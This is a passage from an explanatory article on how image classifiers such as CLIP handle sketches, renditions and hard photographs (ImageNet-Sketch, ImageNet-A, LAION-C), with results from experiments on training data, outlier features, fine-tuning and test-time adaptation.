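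All the robust encoders had a privileged direction. It was weaker after fine-tuning and absent from the networks trained only on ImageNet labels. But the CLIP models trained on ImageNet photographs also had privileged directions, although they had no outlier features and weren't robust, so a privileged direction is not a sign of robustness. In a zero-shot CLIP model, $W$ comes from the text network's representations of the class names, so a few large $\sigma$ values can produce a privileged direction without any unusual image activations.

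To find out which concepts the directions encoded, the researchers used Broden, a set of 63,305 images labelled with 1,197 concepts, including objects, scenes, materials, colours and textures. They counted a direction as encoding a concept if ranking images by their position along it separated those with the concept from those without it, with an average precision of at least 0.9. A random ranking would give about 0.5.

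In two of OpenAI's vision transformers, the concepts that best matched the privileged direction were "meshed", "flecked" and "perforated". After fine-tuning, the best matches were specific places, such as a tennis court in one model and a martial arts gym in the other. If relying on texture makes classifiers fail on sketches, it is surprising that the strongest direction in a model that handles sketches well responds to texture. But this direction may also respond to other things, and the probe doesn't show how the model uses it to classify drawings.

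Robust CLIP encoders also encoded more distinct concepts than fine-tuned models or networks trained on ImageNet labels. But a high count isn't a reliable sign of robustness, because two of the three CLIP models trained on ImageNet photographs encoded relatively many concepts without being robust. The one trained on titles averaged 10.5 concepts per direction, compared with 3.0 for OpenAI's robust ResNet-50. The third, whose captions also included users' tags, encoded barely more than an ordinary ResNet-50. Crabbé and colleagues conclude that the number of concepts depends mainly on the text used in training.

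### Are outlier features a cause of robustness?

Among these models, only the robust ones had outlier features. This is a correlation, and the robust models had also all learned from large and varied collections of web images. Crabbé and colleagues suggest that such data may produce both robustness and outlier features, in which case the outliers would be a by-product. Some earlier work on language models attributed outlier features to Adam, a common training algorithm. Adam can't be sufficient here, because Crabbé and colleagues trained their ImageNet-only ResNets with a variant of it, and these had no outlier features.

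Fine-tuned models give the best evidence that robustness doesn't require outlier features. To check their findings outside the CLIP family, the researchers tested two versions of CoCa, both trained on LAION images. The table shows the results. Effective robustness is again the accuracy on shifted images beyond what ImageNet accuracy predicts.

| CoCa model | ImageNet accuracy | Effective robustness (points) | Kurtosis | Concepts encoded |
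|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, zero-shot | 64% | 24 | 12.0 | 674 |
| ViT-B/32, fine-tuned | 76% | 14 | 3.6 | 530 |
| ViT-L/14, zero-shot | 76% | 34 | 15.5 | 747 |
| ViT-L/14, fine-tuned | 84% | 21 | 4.6 | 629 |

Fine-tuning lowered the larger model's kurtosis most of the way to 3, but the model kept about 60% of its effective robustness. This left it almost as robust as the smaller zero-shot model, whose kurtosis was 12.0. The fine-tuned model's remaining robustness probably did not come from a large outlier feature.

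The main measurements also used ordinary ImageNet images, on which robust and non-robust models can be equally accurate. In a further experiment, Crabbé and colleagues measured kurtosis on the shifted test sets as well. They mixed the weights of each zero-shot model, $\theta_0$, with those of its fine-tuned version, $\theta_1$:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1 in the models trained on OpenAI's and LAION's data, effective robustness and kurtosis both declined. But the number of concepts also declined, and the comparison with the non-robust CLIP models had already ruled that number out as a sign of robustness. The shared decline in robustness and kurtosis during fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that one causes the other.

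Removing directions from the final layer would be a more direct test. Crabbé and colleagues did this, but they started with the least important directions. They could remove about 80% without much effect on accuracy or robustness, and models that weren't robust also kept most of their accuracy. The decisive experiment would remove only the outlier feature from a robust encoder. If accuracy fell much more on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch than on ImageNet, the feature would be part of what makes the model robust.

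Crabbé and colleagues propose a more modest use for kurtosis. Because it can be computed without shifted images, it could give an early indication of how well a model will cope with unfamiliar pictures, before anyone knows what those pictures will look like. A high value would be more informative than a low one, since some robust encoders and all the fine-tuned ones lacked strong outliers. Their measure of robustness is also an average over five test sets, so high kurtosis wouldn't show whether a model is better at unusual photographs or at drawings.

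## Do newer models generalise, or have they seen similar images?

CLIP may score highly on drawings because it has a general ability to recognise objects, or because it learned from many similar drawings. Wang and colleagues found the ImageNet-Sketch images through Google, so most were already on public web pages, and CLIP and its successors learn from images gathered across the web.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, estimates the share of renditions, such as sketches, paintings and graphics, in LAION-200M, a version of LAION with 200 million images and most near duplicates removed. Using automatic classifiers, they put the share at 8% to 14%, compared with 0.4% to 1.2% in ImageNet's training set. Even the lower figure for LAION-200M amounts to about 16 million images.

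### Captions or images?

CLIP differs from an ordinary classifier in several ways, any of which could explain its robustness. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five: the number of training images, the kind of training images, the training captions, the short captions written for the class names at test time, and the contrastive objective (training on matching and non-matching image-caption pairs).

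Fang and colleagues needed photographs with both a class label and an original caption to separate the effect of the captions from that of the images. An older release of ImageNet listed the photographs' web addresses, many of them on Flickr. The researchers used these to retrieve the titles, descriptions and tags that users had written for 463,622 of ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs. A photograph of a payphone, for example, had the title "A Phone Call at Night". The class name appeared in the text for 94% of the photographs.

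They trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image network on these photographs and captions. They also trained a ResNet-50 as an ordinary classifier on the same photographs, using the labels instead of the captions. The table gives top-1 accuracies in percent.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, original captions | 31.5 | 2.7 | 10.9 | 3.0 |
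| Labels, 30% of the photographs | 29.3 | 3.6 | 10.8 | 2.5 |
| CLIP, captions made from the class names | 50.5 | 7.5 | 17.4 | 3.4 |
| Labels, all the photographs | 48.7 | 10.8 | 21.6 | 3.8 |

The first two models have similar ImageNet accuracy, as do the last two, and CLIP does no better on sketches in either pair. OpenAI's CLIP with a ResNet-50 averaged 44% over the five shifted test sets in Crabbé and colleagues' comparison, so the robustness disappeared when CLIP learned from ImageNet's photographs. The models in each pair learned from the same kind of photographs and differed mainly in whether they used captions or labels, which suggests that the robustness came from the training images.

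Fewer than half a million captions may be too few to learn language from, so Fang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the text network from OpenAI's CLIP, which had already learned from 400 million captions. With that network frozen, ImageNet accuracy rose to 38.3%, but sketch accuracy reached only 5.0%, no better than expected from a label-trained classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy.

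A second experiment kept the web images and removed most of the language. Fang and colleagues started with a network trained on the images in YFCC-15M without their text. Its training method, SimCLR, teaches a network to give similar representations to two altered versions of the same image. The researchers then searched the accompanying text for ImageNet class names, used the matches to label 1.7 million images, and trained the network further on those. The resulting classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on all the YFCC images and text scored 37.9% and 19.9%.

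The other explanations did not account for the effective robustness either. Changing the captions for the class names, in over a hundred combinations, raised effective robustness only by making the model less accurate overall. Networks trained on ImageNet with various contrastive objectives had little or no effective robustness. Earlier work had found that training on a random subset of the same images lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

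Captions still matter indirectly, because they let researchers train models on varied web images without paying people to label them. But Fang and colleagues' results don't show why those images help. A model might learn more general features from their variety, or the collection might contain images like those in the tests.

### Measuring similarity to the training images

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, investigated the second possibility by searching LAION-400M, the larger collection from which LAION-200M comes. They used an existing CLIP model to turn each image $a$ into a list of numbers $\phi(a)$, and measured the similarity of two images by the cosine of the angle between their lists:

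$$s(a,b) = \frac{\phi(a)\cdot\phi(b)}{\|\phi(a)\|\,\|\phi(b)\|}$$

The value is 1 for identical images and tends to fall as they differ more in content or style. For a test image $t_i$ and a training set $D$, the similarity of the closest training image is

$$s_i(D) = \max_{x \in D} s(t_i, x).$$

By this measure, LAION-400M has a closer match than ImageNet's training set for 98% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch. Some matches are near duplicates, images so close in CLIP's representation that they are probably the same picture, perhaps slightly shifted or cropped. LAION-400M contains near duplicates of 1,553 drawings (3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch), compared with 18 (0.04%) for ImageNet's training set.

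A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M was more accurate on drawings that had closer matches. It recognised 35% of those whose closest training image had a similarity of about 0.38, and up to 69% of those with duplicates. The duplicates alone can't explain much of its overall score, however. If the model had recognised only 35% of the duplicated drawings instead of 69%, its accuracy on the whole test would have fallen by about

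$$0.031 \times (69-35) \approx 1$$

percentage point.

The overall trend could matter more, but it doesn't prove that close matches raise accuracy. A clear drawing of a cat in a typical pose is probably easy to recognise and also likely to resemble many other drawings on the web. Testing whether the matches themselves help requires removing them from the training data and retraining the model.

### What happens without the close matches?

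Mayilvahanan and colleagues chose a rule that makes LAION no more similar to the test than ImageNet is. For each test drawing $t_i$, they found the similarity of the closest ImageNet training image and removed every LAION image $x$ for which

$$s(t_i,x) > s_i(\text{ImageNet}).$$

If the ImageNet image closest to a drawing of an Afghan hound has a similarity of 0.7, the rule removes every LAION image with a similarity above 0.7 to that drawing. The researchers added ImageNet's training photographs to LAION-200M, so that after the removal the closest match for each drawing was exactly as similar as in ImageNet. They did the same for the other test sets, training a new CLIP model with a ViT-B/32 image network each time.

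| Test set | Test images with near duplicates in ImageNet's training set | Test images with near duplicates in LAION-400M | Training images removed | Accuracy before removal (%) | Accuracy after removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 18 | 1,553 | 8,342,783 | 50.21 | 44.78 |
| ImageNet-R | 104 | 297 | 5,735,749 | 72.90 | 69.48 |
| ImageNet-A | 10 | 5 | 138,852 | 23.33 | 22.99 |
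| ImageNet validation | 1,336 | 70 | 377,340 | 68.66 | 68.62 |

Removing the closest matches from the training data lowered accuracy by about 5 points on ImageNet-Sketch, 3 on ImageNet-R and almost nothing on ImageNet-A. The model trained without close matches to the sketches scored 68.34% on ImageNet and recognised 44.78% of the sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that a model trained only on ImageNet, with the same ImageNet accuracy, would recognise roughly 14% of the sketches, about 30 points fewer.

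They concluded that similar training images contribute to CLIP's accuracy but are not the main reason for it. The experiment does rule out the simplest objection, that CLIP recognises drawings mostly because it has seen the same ones or very similar ones. But it made LAION and ImageNet equal only in how similar their closest image was to each test drawing, not in how many fairly similar images they had. After the removal, the LAION data still had 8.9 million images whose similarity to some test drawing was more than 90% of the cut-off for that drawing, compared with 131,087 in ImageNet's training set.

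### Training without any drawings

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* is the same group's follow-up, and it tests whether drawings in general, rather than close matches, explain the high scores. Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, using the texture-based definitions they also applied to the test sets. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of these images and set a strict threshold, so that about 98% of the images accepted as natural in a check were correctly classified. This gave them LAION-Natural, with 57 million images that are nearly all photographs, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million renditions. They left out the many images that the classifiers could not place with confidence.

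They then trained CLIP models with the same network design on different collections of 57 million images. The table shows the models' average accuracies, in percent, on the cleaned versions of five photographic test sets, including ImageNet-A and ImageNet's validation set, and seven rendition sets, including ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R.

| Training images | Photographic tests | Rendition tests |
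|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| Random LAION-200M images | 36.99 | 39.58 |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 38.97 | 40.78 |

Training on photographs alone more than halved accuracy on renditions but did not reduce accuracy on photographs. Replacing some of the photographs with renditions restored the lost accuracy, so the filtering is unlikely to have just damaged the training data in general. Training on random LAION images worked nearly as well, although the estimates above imply that only about 4.5 to 8 million of them were clear renditions, so a fairly small share of drawings and other artwork seems to be enough.

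Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller collections, down to 4 million images. On most rendition sets, the model trained on photographs was about 40% as accurate as the model trained on random LAION images, at every collection size. They expect the result to hold for larger training sets. That is plausible, but the largest models today learn from billions of images, far more than they tested. They also did not check whether LAION-Natural and LAION-Rendition show the same objects equally often. If some classes appear on the web mainly as drawings, removing the drawings would also leave the model with fewer examples of those classes.

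### Why do the two experiments disagree?

CLIP kept most of its accuracy on sketches when the 2023 experiment removed close matches from the training data, but lost most of its accuracy on renditions when the 2024 experiment removed nearly all renditions. Both results make sense if CLIP learns how drawings work from drawings in general. After close matches to a sketch of an Afghan hound are removed, the training data may still contain drawings of poodles, horses and brooms, as well as Afghan hounds in other poses. From these a model can learn that pen strokes may stand for hair and a blank area for a lit surface, and it can combine this with what it has learned about Afghan hounds from photographs.

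The later paper supports this explanation by examining the earlier paper's pruned training data. Even after close matches to all six test sets were removed, at least 6.4% of the remaining 187 million images were renditions. The model trained on this data therefore had at least 11 million renditions to learn from, roughly three quarters of those that the same strict method finds in LAION-200M.

So the 30-point advantage in the 2023 experiment shows that CLIP can recognise many drawings that have no close match in its training data. It does not show that CLIP could do this without having seen any drawings, which would be a more demanding kind of generalisation. Kempf and colleagues' finding that training on other artistic styles helps is consistent with this.

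The model trained on photographs still scored 17.81%, far above chance, so some of what it learned from photographs carried over. But on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, its effective robustness was much closer to that of classifiers trained on ImageNet than to that of ordinary CLIP models. Training on 57 million photographs instead of about one million did little to help the model generalise from photographs to drawings.

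### Are ImageNet-A's photographs in the training data?

ImageNet-A's photographs came from public sites, where anyone collecting training images could also find them. The dataset has been available to download since 2019, so copies may have spread further.

In LAION-400M, however, the search found near duplicates of only five of the 7,500 photographs, fewer than the ten it found in ImageNet's own training set. Less exact matches don't explain CLIP's accuracy either. About 47% of the photographs have a closer match in LAION-400M than in ImageNet's training set, but when Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed such matches, accuracy fell by only about a third of a point, to 22.99%. A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet scored 4.47%, even though it was about 8 points more accurate than CLIP on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

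On ImageNet-A and two other photographic test sets, the LAION-Natural models, which were trained only on photographs, were about as robust as CLIP models trained on unfiltered LAION data. CLIP's gains on ImageNet-A therefore seem to come from web photographs in general rather than from artwork or copies of the test images. Web photographs may show objects at more sizes and in more settings than ImageNet does, but neither experiment identified which property matters.

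These results apply directly only to models trained on LAION, and those tested here had low scores on ImageNet-A. OpenAI's CLIP with the same ViT-B/32 design scored 31.44% on ImageNet-A, about 10 points more than the version trained on LAION-400M, although the two were almost equally accurate on ImageNet. On sketches, OpenAI's model scored lower, at 42.32% compared with 49.39%. OpenAI has not released its training data, so nobody outside the company can check it for copies. Copies alone would have to account for about 735 additional correct answers to explain the gap on ImageNet-A, which seems unlikely given how few duplicates LAION contains.

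Larger training collections can contain more duplicates of test images. If the number of duplicates grew in proportion to the size of the collection, the 5.4 billion images used for Perception Encoder would contain copies of about 70 ImageNet-A photographs, or 1% of the test. This estimate is rough because different collections draw on different websites and some developers remove test images before training.

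### Does more data help by itself?

Newer models usually learn from more images, but they also tend to be larger, which makes the effect of the data hard to isolate. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They tested the models on ImageNet-R and on photographs with changed colours, overlaid geometric patterns, added objects or ImageNet-C's corruptions. For each kind of change, they measured the failure rate, the share of images that a model classified correctly before the change and incorrectly afterwards. ImageNet-R has no matching originals, so they estimated its failure rate from the model's accuracy on ordinary photographs.

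Across the 36 models, the average failure rate $F$, in percent, fell by about 3.2 points for each tenfold increase in the number of training images. When Zimmerli and colleagues took model size into account as well, they obtained

$$F = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters}).$$

For models of equal size, training on ten times as many images reduces the failure rate by only about half a point. Going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images would therefore reduce it by about 2 points, compared with 13 points in the simpler calculation that ignores model size. Most of the apparent benefit of more data may come from larger models.

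This split is uncertain because the models also differ in design, training method and data quality. Zimmerli and colleagues found that CLIP models of the same design almost always became more robust with larger training sets. But a version of DINOv2 trained on 142 million carefully selected images had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%. Models trained on about 155 times as many images had slightly higher failure rates.

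The 2023 pruning study gives experimental evidence that adding more training images is not enough to improve accuracy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a CLIP model on only the 100 million images in LAION-200M that were most similar to ImageNet-Sketch. It scored 50.21% on the sketches, slightly more than the 48.61% of a model trained on the full collection. The other 100 million images did not improve accuracy on this test, though they may be useful for other tasks.

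### Tests made to be unfamiliar

A test set can also lose its purpose when its images become common in training data. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that this has happened to ImageNet-C, because blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures are easy to find in LAION. They built a replacement, also called LAION-C, from distortions they expected to be rare even on the web. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. The others cover it with stickers or geometric shapes, shift segments of it sideways with false colours, or brighten and darken alternate squares.

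Li and colleagues applied all six distortions at five strengths to ImageNet validation photographs from 16 broad categories, which gave about 131,000 images. To check that these images were less familiar than ImageNet-C, they calculated the Fréchet Inception Distance from LAION, using a CLIP network to represent the images. The distance was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. This supports their claim but doesn't prove that the distortions are absent from web data, which includes photo mosaics and deliberately glitched pictures. They also point out that models do worse on LAION-C, which is weaker evidence because a picture can be hard to recognise without being unfamiliar.

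Researchers tested a large vision transformer trained on 2 billion LAION images and then on ImageNet. They also trained it on other ImageNet photographs with the same distortions. The table shows its accuracy in percent before and after this extra training.

| Distortion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
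| Shifted segments and false colours | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Bright and dark squares | 88.2 | 97.8 |

Before the extra training, the model averaged about 57%, compared with about 6% for guessing among 16 categories. If the distortions were new to it, this is good evidence that web-trained models can cope with some kinds of unfamiliar picture. Training on the distortions then raised the average to about 88%. The same network can therefore look much more robust just because it was trained on the kind of image in the test.

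Nineteen people also took the test, viewing each image for 2.5 seconds. The best of the 58 models roughly matched the best person on the mosaics, vertical lines and shifted segments, and clearly did better on the other three distortions. On the strongest version of the vertical lines, people still beat every model. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because it takes the best of 58 models but the best of only 19 people. Li and colleagues suspect that the models also make use of the background.

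The models' success on LAION-C is consistent with the result for CLIP models trained only on photographs. A photograph covered in stickers still has patches of real fur or feathers between them, while a drawing may have none. Testing the LAION-Natural models on LAION-C would show whether a model can handle these distortions and still fail on drawings because it was not trained on any.

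## Which changes to training and testing raise the scores?

Training on varied web images has raised both scores more than any other change, but the images are expensive to collect and train on. Researchers have also tried smaller changes to the training photographs, the network's design and the way a trained classifier handles each test image. Several of these changes raise one score but leave the other unchanged or lower it.

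### Early attempts on ImageNet-A

Hendrycks and colleagues tested many existing methods on ImageNet-A. Their baseline, the ResNet-50 they had trained from scratch, scored 2.17%. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent. Every row above ResNet-152 uses a ResNet-50.

| Change | What it does | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training on ImageNet | 2.17 |
| Adversarial training | Trains on images with small computed perturbations | 1.68 |
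| Stylised images | Repaints training photographs in the styles of artworks | 2.30 |
| AugMix | Blends several randomly altered versions of a photograph | 3.8 |
| Cutout | Hides a random region of each photograph | 4.4 |
| MoEx | Swaps the average and spread of feature maps between images | 5.5 |
| Mixup | Blends two photographs and their labels | 6.6 |
| CutMix | Pastes a region of one photograph into another and mixes the labels | 7.3 |
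| Places365 pretraining | Trains first on photographs of scenes | 1.56 |
| ImageNet-21K pretraining | Trains first on about 14 million photographs in 21,000 classes | 11.41 |
| ResNet-152 | Uses 152 layers instead of 50 | 6.1 |
| Res2Net-50 | Replaces ResNet-50's blocks with ones that combine patterns at several scales | 14.59 |
| DeiT-small | Vision transformer trained on heavily altered photographs | 19.0 |
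| DeiT-base | Larger version of DeiT-small | 28.2 |

Of the changes to the training photographs, mixing two pictures raised scores the most, but even CutMix added only about 5 points. Repainting added 0.13 points, or about ten photographs, and adversarial training lowered the score by about 37 photographs. Some of the larger gains may just reflect better ordinary accuracy, because ImageNet-A scores rise steeply once a classifier becomes more accurate than the filter model.

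Hendrycks and colleagues also trained the baseline further on 80% of ImageNet-A and tested it on the other 20%. Its top-1 accuracy was below 2% and its top-5 accuracy below 5%, whereas random guessing would give 0.5% and 2.5%. Training on about 30 extra photographs per class apparently didn't help the network classify the rest. On LAION-C, by contrast, training on the test's own distortions raised accuracy by about 31 points. The comparison is loose because the LAION-C network was much stronger to begin with. But the results may also differ because a distortion such as a mosaic changes every photograph in a similar way, while ImageNet-A's photographs are hard for many different reasons.

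### Architecture or training recipe?

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that better network designs were more promising than training on altered photographs or on ten times as much labelled data. DeiT-small beat Res2Net-50, which has a similar number of parameters, but they cautioned that DeiT-small's design may not explain the whole difference. Its training included Mixup, which had added about 4 points to a ResNet-50.

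In a later comparison, *Robust ART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) trained 49 network designs with nearly the same recipe. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 scored 3.9% on ImageNet-A, not far above ResNet-50's 2.1%. DeiT-base has essentially the same design as ViT-B/16, so most of its 28.2% score probably comes from its training.

Tang and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks are more robust to natural shifts than transformers when size and training are comparable. The ImageNet-A results only partly support this, because the best network was Swin-B, a transformer that limits attention to local windows. Training every network with the same recipe can also favour some designs over others. With the shared recipe, ViT-B/16 reached only 66.7% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. A recipe intended for transformers raised this to 75.1% and its ImageNet-A score to 6.5%.

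The benefit of extra data depends on the network too. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K raised ResNet-50's score on ImageNet-A from 2.1% to 8.1%, and ViT-B/16's from 3.8% to 23.1%. Hendrycks and colleagues had tried the extra data only with a ResNet-50, which probably made it look less useful than it is.

Adversarial training can help more when a model starts with a low score. One version raised ViT-B/16's ImageNet-A score from 3.9% to 5.0% under the shared recipe. Under the transformer recipe, the score rose by only 0.1 points, though Tang and colleagues also used much smaller perturbations there.

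### Penalising small local patterns

Wang and colleagues built ImageNet-Sketch to test a method called patch-wise adversarial regularisation. "Adversarial" here means that two parts of the network are trained towards opposite goals.

The first layer of a convolutional network turns an image into a grid in which each position holds a list of numbers describing one small patch, 11 pixels wide in AlexNet. Wang and colleagues added a side classifier that predicts the image's label from one of these lists at a time, using the same weights at every position. They trained the side classifier to succeed and the first layer to make it fail, while still training the full network to classify the image correctly. If a patch of fur is enough to predict "Afghan hound", this training pushes the first layer to stop passing on that clue in a form that predicts the label by itself. The later layers then have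 to combine information from several patches.

Let $g$ be the first layer, $f$ the rest of the network, $h$ the side classifier and $L$ the error on the correct label $y$. With $M$ positions in the grid, the main network minimises

$$L\big(f(g(x)),\,y\big) - \frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_{p=1}^{M} L\big(h(g(x)_p),\,y\big),$$

averaged over the training images, while the side classifier minimises

$$\frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_{p=1}^{M} L\big(h(g(x)_p),\,y\big).$$

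The minus sign in the first expression rewards the main network when the side classifier is wrong, and $\lambda$ sets the size of that reward.

Wang and colleagues trained an ImageNet-trained AlexNet with this penalty for five more passes over the photographs. Its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch rose from 12.04% to 13.06%. HEX, an earlier method from some of the same researchers, reached 12.92%. Applying the penalty to the second layer, where patches are larger, gave 12.66%. Altering the training photographs as well raised the penalised network's accuracy to 14.94%, a larger gain than the penalty gave.

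The small net gain hides many changed answers. Both networks were right on 5,025 drawings, the original AlexNet alone on 1,098 and the penalised version alone on 1,617. The new version therefore gained 519 correct answers overall, while 2,715 drawings changed from right to wrong or the reverse. If the two networks were equally good, those 2,715 should split about evenly, with a standard deviation of

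$$\frac{\sqrt{2{,}715}}{2} \approx 26.$$

The actual split is about 260 away from even, so a lucky choice of drawings is very unlikely to explain the gain. However, some of the changed answers probably come from the additional training itself, since any further training changes a network's weights.

AlexNet labelled a drawing of a stethoscope "hook" and a drawing of a tricycle "safety pin", and the penalised version got both right. A hook-like curve is a small shape rather than a texture, so these corrections fit the view that classifiers rely on local shape. But patches of 11 pixels are too small to contain most eyes, ears or wheels, so the penalty may leave much of that reliance in place. This could be one reason the gain is small.

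### Learning from drawings without labels

Another approach, domain-adversarial training, adds unlabelled drawings to the labelled photographs used for training. A second classifier predicts from the main network's internal representation whether an image is a photograph or a drawing. Training pushes the main network to make the two indistinguishable, in the hope that what it learned from labelled photographs will then apply to drawings. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, this raised AlexNet's score on ImageNet-Sketch to 13.60%, slightly more than their own method achieved without training on any drawings.

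SketchTransfer, the nine-class doodle test from Lamb and colleagues, shows that this approach can also lower scores. The table compares the steps towards its best method. All the rows below the first use instance normalisation, which gives each feature map the same average and spread in every image and so removes some overall differences in contrast and style.

| Training | Accuracy on doodles (%) |
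|---|---|
| Labelled photographs | 23.3 |
| With instance normalisation | 35.8 |
| With domain-adversarial training on unlabelled doodles | 30.3 |
| With consistency training on unlabelled doodles | 41.2 |
| With several methods combined, including both of these | 58.9 |
| Labelled doodles | 87.3 |

Instance normalisation raised the score by more than 12 points without using any doodles, but adding domain-adversarial training then lowered it by more than 5. Domain-adversarial training tries to make the network's representations of photographs and doodles similar overall. The network may still represent doodled cats like photographed dogs, and the method can't detect this because it has no labels for the doodles. Wang and colleagues note that the theory behind such methods does not guarantee that they will work on the new kind of image.

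Consistency training finds the slight alteration to each unlabelled doodle that would most change the network's answer, then trains the network to give nearly the same answer despite the alteration. The combined method improved most on animals, while a network trained only on photographs did best on aeroplanes, trucks and ships.

### Adjusting a classifier to each test image

A classifier can also adapt after its training has ended. Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021), in *MEMO*, proposed a method that adjusts a network's weights for a single unlabelled test image. It makes $B$ altered copies of the image, $\tilde{x}_1,\dots,\tilde{x}_B$, and averages the network's class probabilities over them:

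$$\bar p_k = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} p_k(\tilde{x}_b)$$

It then changes the weights to reduce the entropy of this average,

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_k \bar p_k \ln \bar p_k,$$

which is low when one class has nearly all the probability. Finally, the adjusted network classifies the original image.

MEMO averages the predictions before computing entropy so that confident answers that disagree still give a high entropy. Suppose the network gives one copy of a photograph 90% "alligator" and 10% "cliff", and another copy the reverse. Each answer has an entropy of only 0.33, but their average is 50% for each class, with an entropy of 0.69. To make this entropy low, the network must become confident about the same class on both copies. That class may be wrong, so MEMO can also make the network more confident in a mistake.

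Taesiri and colleagues tested MEMO on three ResNet-50s with 16 copies of each image, altered either with the usual AugMix or only by random cropping and enlarging. The second network was trained partly with DeepAugment, which distorts photographs by passing them through altered image-processing networks. Each cell shows accuracy in percent on ImageNet-A, then on ImageNet-Sketch.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Without MEMO | MEMO with AugMix | MEMO with zoom only |
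|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00 / 24.09 | 0.83 / 27.63 | 1.31 / 27.53 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 3.87 / 32.62 | 5.35 / 35.70 | 5.76 / 35.65 |
| MoEx and CutMix | 7.97 / 23.96 | 11.21 / 27.07 | 13.61 / 26.80 |

The ordinary network scores 0.00% on ImageNet-A, probably because it has the same weights as one of the networks used to filter the test's images. The one Hendrycks and colleagues trained from scratch scores 2.17%. Both versions of MEMO raised the scores of all three networks on both tests. Zooming alone was somewhat better on ImageNet-A, almost as good on sketches, and faster, taking about 0.65 seconds per image instead of 1.15.

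Averaging ResNet-50's predictions over zoomed-in crops, without changing its weights, raised its accuracy on ImageNet-A from 0.21% to 6.23% but lowered it on ImageNet-Sketch from 22.91% to 17.80%. A close crop helps when a dragonfly takes up a small part of a photograph, but it may show only a few lines of a drawing that fills the page. MEMO with zoomed crops probably avoids this problem because its final prediction comes from the standard view of the drawing.

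When Taesiri and colleagues averaged CLIP ViT-L/14's predictions over zoomed-in crops, its accuracy fell by 3.1 points on ImageNet-A and 2.2 on sketches. Averaging over the ten standard crops, which remove much less of the image, raised its accuracy by 5.6 and 3.8 points.

Newer methods adapt CLIP as a stream of test images arrives. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) reports one that beats the strongest competing method by 0.8 points on ImageNet-A and 1.7 on ImageNet-Sketch. It beats BATCLIP, another method, by 6.8 and 10.2 points respectively. The competing methods' scores come from an earlier paper, so differences in set-up could explain some of the smaller margins.

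### Fine-tuning CLIP without losing its robustness

Crabbé and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ImageNet usually makes CLIP-like models lose some of their effective robustness. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) proposed a simple remedy, averaging the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. This probably works because fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot weights and does not move them very far, so the units of the two networks still correspond.

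On shifted images, the CLIP mixture beat earlier fine-tuning methods by 4 to 6 points and zero-shot CLIP by 1 to 9 points. Its ImageNet accuracy was at least as high as after ordinary fine-tuning. With BASIC-L, mixing raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy by 0.4 points on ImageNet and by 2 to 11 points on average under distribution shift. Users therefore may not have to choose between the fine-tuned model's accuracy and the original's robustness.

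*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) fine-tunes with a penalty on changes in the function the network computes, rather than changes in its weights. This improved average accuracy on shifted images for four CLIP models of different sizes and designs, and ViT-L/14 gained most on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) instead penalises the function's complexity, and reports gains on ImageNet and on all five shifted tests it used, including ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch.

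### Does a gain on one test carry over to the other?

Changes that raise the score on one test often fail to raise it on the other. The table lists changes that Taesiri and colleagues measured on both tests, and gives the difference in score, in percentage points, from the same kind of network without the change.

| Change | Network | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with MoEx and CutMix | ResNet-50 | +8.0 | −0.1 |
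| Training with DeepAugment and AugMix | ResNet-50 | +3.9 | +8.5 |
| MEMO with AugMix | ResNet-50 | +0.8 | +3.5 |
| Averaging over zoomed-in crops | ResNet-50 | +6.0 | −5.1 |
| Averaging over zoomed-in crops | CLIP ViT-L/14 | −3.1 | −2.2 |
| Averaging over ten standard crops | CLIP ViT-L/14 | +5.6 | +3.8 |

Retraining ResNet-50 without any special method already adds about 2 points on ImageNet-A. Beyond that, MoEx and CutMix add about 6 points, and DeepAugment and AugMix add about 2.

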